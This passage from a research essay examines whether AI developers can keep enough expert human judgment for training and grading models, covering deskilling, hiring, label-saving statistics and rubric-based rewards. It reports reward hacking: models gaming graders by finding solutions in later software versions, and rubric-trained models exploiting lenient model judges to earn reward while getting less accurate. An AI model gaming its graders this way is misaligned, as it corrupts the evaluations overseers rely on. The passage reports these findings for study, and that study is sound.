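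This claim is too broad if it covers all knowledge work. A program can check whether an agent filed an expense report correctly or built the right table in a spreadsheet. One founder told Barber and Denain that such office tasks would "explode" in 2026 because laboratories want work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Advanced mathematics, which Al-Dahle cites as a field that could wither, fits the argument especially badly because a proof checker's verdict is as clear as the result of a game of Go. If mathematicians became rare, people would understand less mathematics, but a model could still learn from the proof checker.

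The claim holds better for work where several results pass the check but some are much better than others. A researcher at a newer AI lab told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests but differ in design quality. The problem is greater in legal strategy, treatment plans and research.

People also have to build the automatic checks. Barber and Denain's interviewees described many rounds of revision to stop models from gaming a grader, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the software the models were supposed to repair. Once the grader works, it can score any number of attempts without further expert time, though, like a reward model, it repeats any mistakes its makers left in it.

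### Do judges need to have done junior work?

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains why professions depend on junior work. The title refers to Gary Becker's point that a firm has little reason to pay for general training, since a rival can then hire the trainee. Professional firms solve this by giving trainees work that earns money. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts lower pay in return for learning, and the firm recovers the cost of training before the associate leaves.

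If software reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the associate's training. The firm would then have to train associates at its own expense, and a competitor could hire them away by offering a higher salary. An industry could therefore need more senior people and still fail to train them.

In Garicano's account, junior work pays for training. Automating that work is more worrying if the routine tasks also build judgment. Subsidies or longer courses could replace contract review if it mainly pays for the hours an associate spends with a partner, but money alone won't replace it if reading five hundred contracts is how a lawyer learns to notice an odd clause. Al-Dahle assumes that routine work does build judgment, and describes expert judgment as partly a "felt sense that something is off".

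The dependence also differs between professions. A new doctor must complete supervised clinical training before practising alone, and a hospital can't skip that stage even if a model writes good discharge notes. Software companies, banks and consultancies face no comparable rule. Al-Dahle's argument is therefore strongest in fields where each employer decides how many beginners to train.

### Does using AI weaken existing skill?

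Even fully trained experts may lose judgment if AI does the work that kept them in practice. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres before and after the centres introduced AI that helps spot these growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share that found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

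The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor can find. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of the examination. Only 19 doctors took part. The average number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though a true skill loss should have affected both. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it.

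Other evidence is mixed. Margondai and colleagues regard aviation as the best-established case. Pilots who rely on automation retain most of their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These skills are closer to an evaluator's work than manual flying is. By contrast, reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that students who used calculators got better at calculation and problem-solving.

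A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to set up the problem, whereas a language model can do the whole assignment. In an early experiment, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of those who used a language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Other researchers have since criticized the experiment's analysis and reporting, and people who cannot quote an essay may still be able to judge it.

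In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw more alarming conclusions from much of the same literature. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking and vigilance that overseers need, and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the basic skills for judging it. Their position paper relies partly on the colonoscopy and essay studies. Margondai and colleagues call the question open, which seems right for trained experts. Beginners are more worrying because, unlike experts who stop practising, they may never have learned the skill.

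### Is AI removing junior jobs?

The figure behind Al-Dahle's last premise comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment through online profiles. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI is gutting the next generation of talent* that SignalFire found the 15 largest technology companies had cut their hiring of new graduates by more than half since 2019. Graduates' share of these companies' hires had fallen from 15% before the pandemic to 7%.

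If the number of graduates hired and their share of all hires both fell by just over half, total hiring must have been close to its pre-pandemic level. The companies had mostly replaced graduates with more experienced people. A slump that reduced all hiring equally could not have lowered graduates' share.

But the comparison starts three years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, and interest rates then rose sharply, which made investors less willing to fund growth. Both could reduce graduate hiring in particular. Companies that hired too many beginners in 2021 would later have a surplus of people with a few years' experience. They could fill vacancies from their own surplus or their competitors' without training anyone new, whether or not they used AI.

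Wider data also fit both explanations. Garicano cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that unemployment since the pandemic had risen, in relative terms, by 30% among new graduates and 18% among all workers. He calls such evidence the weakest type of correlation, names economic cycles and the overhiring of 2021 as other possible causes, and knew of no careful work attributing the decline to AI when he wrote. According to Nolan, US employers named AI as the reason for just over 10,000 job cuts in the first seven months of 2025. That number is small, but it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to advertise, and not advertising jobs would be the easiest way for a firm to stop training beginners.

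Some managers describe the mechanism directly. Garicano quotes a newspaper column in which a technology executive said the company had stopped hiring programmers below the level that usually requires three to seven years' experience, because AI could do the simpler tasks. Anecdotes like this make the mechanism credible but don't measure its size. A better test would compare hiring of beginners for jobs that AI can largely do with hiring of beginners for other jobs at the same companies. Higher interest rates should reduce both, while AI should mainly affect the first.

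Al-Dahle's causal claim is therefore plausible but unproven. The future supply of evaluators depends less on what caused the decline than on whether it lasts. A profession that trains half as many people will have fewer experts later, even if interest rates caused the entire decline. But hiring should recover from a temporary slump, while it may never recover if AI has permanently taken over the work.

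### Raters who hand the work to a model

If some of the people paid to judge AI let a model do the judging, counting them overstates the supply of human judgment. A contractor paid a fixed sum per task can finish sooner by asking a chatbot for the answer. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that this was one of the main difficulties in managing contractors: "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, but such software can't show whether she used a model on her phone.

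虎嗅网 reports that suppliers in China passed an order worth 5 million yuan (about $700,000) down a chain of subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Other suppliers paid experts for the use of their names. In response, buyers have trained models with and without each supplier's data and permanently dropped suppliers whose data don't help.

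An interview remark and a trade report show that buyers worry about the problem, but they don't show how common it is. Even if it is only moderately common, it could do damage, because raters who consult the same model share its errors, and a buyer who checks only for agreement won't notice. The buyer would also be paying $100 an hour for a judgment that a model could have supplied for a few cents, while believing that a person had checked it.

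Mitchell and colleagues describe a related loop. Developers train models partly on feedback from users. If users become less critical as they rely on AI more, their weaker judgments help train the next model.

### Why the pool can grow now and shrink later

So far the market shows no sign of running out of people. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September. By July 2026 it had passed $2 billion. China's six largest AI laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more of this business.

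The evidence that pay is rising is weaker. ddkang writes that the cost of human labour for training data has increased consistently, and $400 an hour is far above what a general rater earns. But some of the increase must come from a change in who does the work, because replacing general raters with lawyers raises average pay even if no lawyer gets a rise.

Some of the new workers lost their previous jobs to automation. Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes professionals who took work with Mercor after losing their jobs, including an automotive journalist laid off in 2024. Katya's case is similar. If AI displaces more professionals, developers will have more trained people to choose from and may not need to raise pay to attract them.

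But these people acquired their skills before they lost their jobs. A laid-off accountant who becomes a full-time rater adds to the number of raters but not to the number of people who understand accounting. The accountant may also become a worse judge after several years away from practice, because tax law and accounting standards change. Raters are still a small share of most professions, so their number can rise for years while those professions shrink.

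How quickly a profession gets smaller depends on its size as well as on how many people join. Suppose a speciality has 3,000 experts, and 1 in 30 leaves each year. At first 100 people leave and 100 join, so the number is stable. Then the number joining falls to 50 a year and stays there. As a share of its original size, the pool after t years is

$$S_t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^t$$

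After ten years the pool has about 2,570 experts, 14% fewer than at the start. After thirty years it has about 2,040, 32% fewer than at the start, and the number continues to fall toward 1,500. The decline slows because fewer people leave each year as the pool shrinks. If instead everyone worked for exactly thirty years and then retired, the pool would be 17% smaller after ten years and 50% smaller after thirty.

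The most experienced experts are the last to become scarce. If judging the hardest outputs takes ten years' experience, the number of qualified judges doesn't change for the first ten years after hiring falls, since they all started before the drop. After twenty years, it is 14% lower. If hiring returned to normal in the tenth year, the number of qualified judges would still fall for another decade as the smaller intakes reached ten years' experience.

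Graduate hiring that halved after 2019 could therefore have had only a small effect on the supply of senior judges by 2026, so today's busy market doesn't disprove Al-Dahle's argument. The same delay gives developers time to change how they use experts, and demand for experts may not last that long. Palazzolo suspects in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that the boom in companies selling expert data may soon pass, and OpenAI forecasts that its spending on training data will fall well before 2030.

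A loss of skill among working experts would take effect sooner. If relying on AI makes people worse at judging without it, it affects everyone who uses the tools, including those with thirty years' experience. If AI caused the whole decline in the colonoscopy figures, they would imply a 21% drop in what each expert notices. A drop that large would do more harm within a few years than halving recruitment would in ten.

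## Getting more from a small number of expert labels

A developer can let a model do most of the labelling and keep the experts for the cases where their judgment matters most. How many expert labels this saves depends on whether the labels are for training a model or measuring its accuracy. In some experiments, training took surprisingly few human labels. But if the model being measured is better than the model judging it, measuring its accuracy still takes at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge.

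### Sending experts only the hard items

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, compared full human labelling with routing, in which a model labels most items and people label only those it probably got wrong. They used two public datasets, one with 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and one with 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following written instructions.
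2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it to score the same comparisons. For each one, they subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the answer it preferred.
3. They sort the comparisons by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits a pattern found in many other comparisons, so they keep it. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts such a pattern, so they reverse it without asking anyone. People label comparisons between these extremes, starting next to the reversed ones, where GPT-4o's labels are least reliable.
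4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the GPT-4o labels that look safest. Then the next round begins.

The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest. With human labels for 6% of the chatbot comparisons, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With labels for 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Without any human labels, repeating the rounds barely helped.

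Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared their answers with those of a model trained only on demonstrations:

| Source of the labels | Win rate, chatbot answers | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% chosen by routing | 58.1% | 62.3% |
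| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Routing did slightly better than full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their method leaving out noisy labels.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers took every human label from the public dataset instead of collecting new ones. They had already cleaned those labels by training a reward model on all of them and reversing the ones that contradicted its predictions, which was 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. Many of the reversed labels probably were mistakes, since language models trained on the cleaned data did better. But the cleaning also made the labels fit patterns that a reward model can learn, so they were easier to predict than new human judgments would be.

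Even a 94% reduction in labels may leave too much work for experts. Six percent of 161,000 comparisons is about 9,700 labels. If each takes five minutes, the total is about 800 hours, which a large developer can easily manage. But one expert would need almost 40 years if each label took a working day, as with a careful review of a research paper.

Routing also misses errors that a model makes confidently. Suppose GPT-4o misses the interaction between warfarin and a certain antibiotic, and so picks the dangerous answer every time. The reward model would learn this as a reliable pattern, and the method would keep the labels without showing them to a physician. If GPT-4o happened to get one such case right, the method might even reverse the correct label. Xu and colleagues have the user check some of the confident labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the data, or about 160 comparisons at most. If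 1% of the confident labels shared a misconception, a sample of 160 would contain no example of it about one time in five, and would often contain only one or two. A developer could have experts check a larger random sample of these labels, but this would save less of the experts' time.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, chose which items to compare using the format of Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar records. Combined with an estimate of how informative each comparison would be, this format beat the other methods they tested when the labelling budget was small. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, and picks the most promising mixture. The paper reports tests on reward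 models and best-of-n sampling, but not on reinforcement learning.

### Using human labels as examples for models

The Chinese company Skywork AI used human labels to guide models that did the rest of the labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million comparisons from public datasets, almost all of which contained prompts or answers written by models. Many of the existing labels were unreliable.

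In the first stage, which had eight rounds, people carefully labelled some of the comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human labels. For each comparison that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the unverified data. They gave these, along with similar comparisons that people had labelled, to a group of language models and combined the models' judgments. Xu and colleagues would have sent such difficult items to people.

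The second stage involved no further human labeling. The researchers trained another reward model on the human labels alone and used it, together with the best reward model from the first stage and the language models, to filter the remaining data. They ended up with 26 million comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

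Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the final dataset, though the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

The few human labels mattered a great deal. In a test of a single round, filtering new data with language models alone improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points. How the people worked mattered too:

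| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus notes from a model on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The same, plus search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

A developer with a fixed number of expert hours may therefore gain more by equipping the experts well than by rushing them through more items.

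Liu and colleagues also had language models and people without AI tools relabel some of the human-labelled data. On objective questions, models that saw similar human-labelled examples matched the original labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the people. However, the original annotators had used AI tools, which may have brought their labels closer to the models'.

The project shows how to get more from trained generalists, but it is less informative about experts. The annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison, gave priority to objective and uncontroversial ones, and discarded any they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues write that, without paying for expert annotation, language models with tools were the only practical option for comparisons that required a domain expert. Their method therefore removed or automated many of the comparisons for which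 a developer would most need an expert.

### Correcting a model judge

Developers also need expert labels to find out how good a model is. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers to medical questions is correct. A model judge can grade 10,000 answers overnight, but it may be too lenient. Prediction-powered estimation measures that leniency on a small random sample and subtracts it:

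$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here s̃ is the judge's verdict on an answer and s is the expert's, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The judge alone grades N answers, and both grade another n. If the judge passes 80% of the 10,000 answers, the first term is 0.80. If pharmacists pass 73% of another 400 and the judge passes 81% of the same 400, the correction is −0.08 and the estimate is 72%.

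The estimate is right on average even if the judge is systematically wrong, because the experts measure the judge's error directly. Its precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. If they follow only loosely, the correction is so noisy that the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative.

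Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3. They proved that no other unbiased method can do better if the expert sample is random and the method has only these verdicts to go on.

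### Why the saving stops at half

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues applies when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. A developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many answers the judge grades.

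An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 900 out of 1,000 questions right and the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers. The judge then makes 100 grading errors, as many as the model's own mistakes. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and its errors are all false alarms, so it also flags 100 correct answers. A flagged answer is then as likely to be right as wrong. Other judges with the same 90% agreement are less useful:

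| Answers the judge flags as wrong | Expert labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| All 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones | About 560 |
| 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones | About 800 |
| None | 1,000 |

The judge in the last row approves everything, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time only because the model is usually right. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge can replace experts. As the model and the judge improve together, the best-case reduction in expert labels approaches half but never exceeds it.

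Dorner and colleagues measured the saving in practice on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. The best possible saving stayed below half except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far smaller. Those models are now old, but the theorem applies to any model and judge that meet its condition.

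Replacing expert labels entirely with a model's judgments can make a better model look worse. Suppose a new model correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. If the judge grades by comparing answers with its own, it counts each of those extra correct answers as a mistake. Among such models, the best one disagrees with the judge most often and so ranks last. Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal by using GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and artificially improved versions of it. When Llama 3 70B graded the ten best real models on MMLU, the ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

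The limit is higher when grading is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a third as many errors as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of six. Dorner and colleagues also considered analysing each subject separately, since a judge may be stronger in some subjects than others, but this rarely exceeded a factor of two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and mistaken approvals into the estimate. This could save more expert labels if those rates are reliably known from earlier tests, but a judge's errors may change when it grades a new model.

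The theorem also applies when the cheap judges are people. If the majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the model, using that vote can at best halve the number of expert labels a developer needs.

The 94% saving that Xu and colleagues reported does not contradict the cap of half, because the cap applies to estimating accuracy and they were training a reward model. A reward model can learn a pattern from a few well-chosen labels and apply it to thousands of similar items without anyone knowing exactly how many errors remain. Estimating accuracy requires a random sample, because the hard items routed to experts would make the model look worse than it is. A developer who routes items to experts during training therefore needs a separate random sample of expert labels to find out whether the training worked.

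### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Both approaches assume that some expert can judge each item. A difficult diagnosis may span several specialities, so no doctor can name the disease, although a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

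Suppose each question has K possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of questions on which the specialist rules out the model's answer. If the model is right, this never happens. If it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so the specialist rules it out with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad A = 1-(K-1)q$$

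With four options and 1,000 questions, if specialists rule out the model's answer 100 times, q is 0.1 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. The standard error is

$$(K-1)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = 3\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. If experts had named the right answer to all 1,000 questions, it would have been 1.4 points. Matching that precision would take about 3,860 ruled-out answers. The exchange rate gets much worse with more options and a weaker model. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 ruled-out answers to replace one correct answer.

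The formula works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. If specialists ruled out the most obviously wrong option, it would rarely be the model's answer, and the estimate of the model's accuracy would be too high. In the example, if they ruled out the model's answer 40 times instead of 100, the estimate would rise from 70% to 88%. Yin and colleagues avoid this by assigning one specialist to each option. For each question, they pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field.

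When the specialist says yes, that gives the full answer. With four options per question, 1,000 questions would yield about 250 full answers and 750 ruled-out options. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. In the example, this would reduce the standard error to about 2.2 points, even though each specialist answered only a yes-or-no question about their own field.

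Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from existing answer keys without involving specialists, so their experiments test the statistics but not whether real specialists can rule out options. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, estimates of a small OpenAI model's accuracy from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the figure from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average estimate was within a percentage point of the true figure, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points. Each question has ten possible answers, so they also tried nine times as many ruled-out options together with 300 full answers, which reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points. When a model classified Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, ruled-out options alone were almost useless with only about 500 reports.

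The researchers also used the estimates to improve AI systems. They ran two programs that search for good ways to organise a model's work, such as having it draft an answer and then check it. They scored each design by its estimated accuracy. The resulting designs beat handmade ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. This is weaker evidence about training, because the search changed how the models worked together without changing the models themselves. Yin and colleagues also tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better.

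Real specialists would make mistakes, and asking more questions wouldn't remove the resulting bias. If 2% of the ruled-out options were in fact correct, the estimate in the example would fall from 70% to about 66%. Specialities also overlap. For example, chest pain can involve both the heart and the lungs. A cautious doctor may also not want to rule anything out.

The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in that form. For example, when a large piece of software fails for an unknown reason, the engineers responsible for each component may be able to rule it out as the cause. A legal memo or a research paper is harder to divide up, because its main flaw may be something no one thought to list.

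## Replacing the rater with written criteria, model judges or automatic checks

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than experts can supply. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical questions and had it write 16 answers to each, or about 320,000 answers in a single pass. At five minutes per answer, physicians would need more than 26,000 hours to grade them. Instead, people can define a good answer in advance and have a model or program score the answers.

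The methods in this table run from the most human judgment per answer to the least:

| Method | What people supply | What decides whether a new answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | A judgment of every answer | An expert |
| Expert-written rubric | Weighted criteria for each question | A model applying the expert's criteria |
| Generated rubric | A reference answer, or a choice between two answers | A model applying criteria that a model wrote |
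| Model judge with general principles | One list of principles for all questions | A model using its own judgment |
| Automatic check | An answer key, tests or a formal statement | A program |

Yang and colleagues sort similar methods into five levels by how much continuing human work they need, from people judging every answer at the lowest level to an idealised loop in which models, tasks and rewards develop together at the highest. Higher levels are not necessarily more reliable. They warn that the risk of correlated errors grows as rewards depend less on independent evidence.

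### From an expert's judgment to a reward

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, has a well-known set of rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. That is about 19 conversations per physician. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one expectation and carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. Graders can then use the same criteria to score any number of answers from any number of models. Rubrics for office work can be much longer. 虎嗅网 reports that experts split some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and a few into more than 100.

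A rubric from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset shows how the scoring works. The question concerns a man weighing 65 kg whose blood has become dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose the model writes one answer that recommends the cautious dose and another that recommends the full dose:

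| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says that the deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | No | No |
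| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | No | Yes |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risks | −1 | No | Yes |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

In this formula, w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer therefore earns points for having desirable properties and avoiding undesirable ones. The weights add up to 23, ignoring the minus sign. The cautious answer earns 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 points, plus 1 for avoiding the pitfall, so its reward is 18/23, or 0.78. The full-dose answer earns 8/23, or 0.35.

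The training algorithm then compares each answer with the others the model wrote for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the cautious answer gets +1.4 and becomes more likely, while the full-dose answer gets −0.75 and becomes less likely.

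A lenient judge can reverse this. The full-dose answer shows the calculation but never notes a lower dose, so it meets half of the fourth criterion. If it also calls the acidosis severe without advising caution, it meets half of the fifth. A judge that credits both criteria raises the answer's reward to 13/23, or 0.57, which is above the group's average, so training would make the dangerous answer more likely.

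Weighted sums also let an answer's good points make up for a dangerous mistake. *ClinConsensus*, which tests models on Chinese clinical cases, instead gives credit only when an answer meets enough of the criteria.

### How well models apply the criteria

HealthBench checked its model judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of the same 60,896 physician grades. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.709 in the original check and 0.707 in the repeat. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't. Full agreement scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5.

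Physicians don't agree with one another much more than that. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports agreement of 0.672 between physicians and 0.698 between physicians and Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model. But on 52 of the conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found higher agreement for physicians (0.728) than for model judges (0.667 to 0.674). A good model judge therefore agrees with a physician about as often as a second physician would. This supports using models for the shared criteria, but most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation, and these checks don't cover them.

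A model judge can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still be a riskier rater. Two physicians who disagree with a third probably do so for different reasons, while a single model judge applies the same misreading to every answer in a training run.

### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric versions, the judge read the criteria and gave each answer a single mark out of ten, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

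| How the model trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from a judge with no criteria | 23.9% |
| Marks from a judge that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores are close enough to count as equal. Of the two model-written rubrics, the one written with a reference answer scored almost four points higher. For a developer short of experts, this suggests that an expert who writes one good answer per question may contribute as much to training as one who writes a full list of criteria.

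GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the test, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Separate experiments used multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's biases have little effect on the score. The best rubric method's relative gain over marks given without criteria was up to 7% on those questions, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

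Developers can also generate rubrics from choices between answers. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, had a large model compare a preferred answer with a rejected one, quote the passages that made the difference, and write criteria that explained the choice. They discarded any rubric that did not lead a judge to the same choice. With 3,000 such examples, they trained a rubric writer whose criteria helped an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge beat larger reward models on average across three benchmarks. They also found a lot of padding in earlier generated rubrics, as removing one or two criteria from each and retraining lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

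### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

A year after *Rubrics as Rewards*, Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the gain from rubrics is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

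With the weak judge, rewards kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weakly judged medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and the model lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The judge's mistakes therefore made part of the training useless, but the model still scored higher than before training.

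The mistakes resembled the lenient verdicts in the bicarbonate example. Judges marked a criterion as met when an answer met only part of it, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Each kind made up roughly a third of the cases.

A better judge reduces these mistakes, but the panel judged that the medical model trained with the strong judge still improved on the rubric while getting worse overall. When panel members used the rubric to compare it with the same model before training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

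The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that an answer could satisfy by containing a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format carried 90.2% of the weight. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. An automated system wrote the rubrics in this experiment, but HealthBench's physicians also put most of their weight, 76.1%, on inclusion. Gunjal and colleagues had similar difficulty specifying mistakes to penalise. Removing the pitfall criteria from their generated rubrics made no difference to the trained model, and they suggest that writing useful ones requires human knowledge of likely mistakes.

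*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two commercial benchmarks, on pathology reports and clinical-trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models. Writing better penalties may therefore be a good use of scarce expert time.

Other work tries to limit the gaming with little or no extra expert time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in generated rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when to stop training. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning what the rubric's writers wanted. In all four main runs, it peaked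 within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, but with the weak judge, the training reward did not show when to stop.

These findings are limited because the panel consists of models, which may share a bias against long answers, and because the study ran each configuration only once. The study also did not test whether rebalancing the criteria would prevent the decline.

### Model judges that follow general principles

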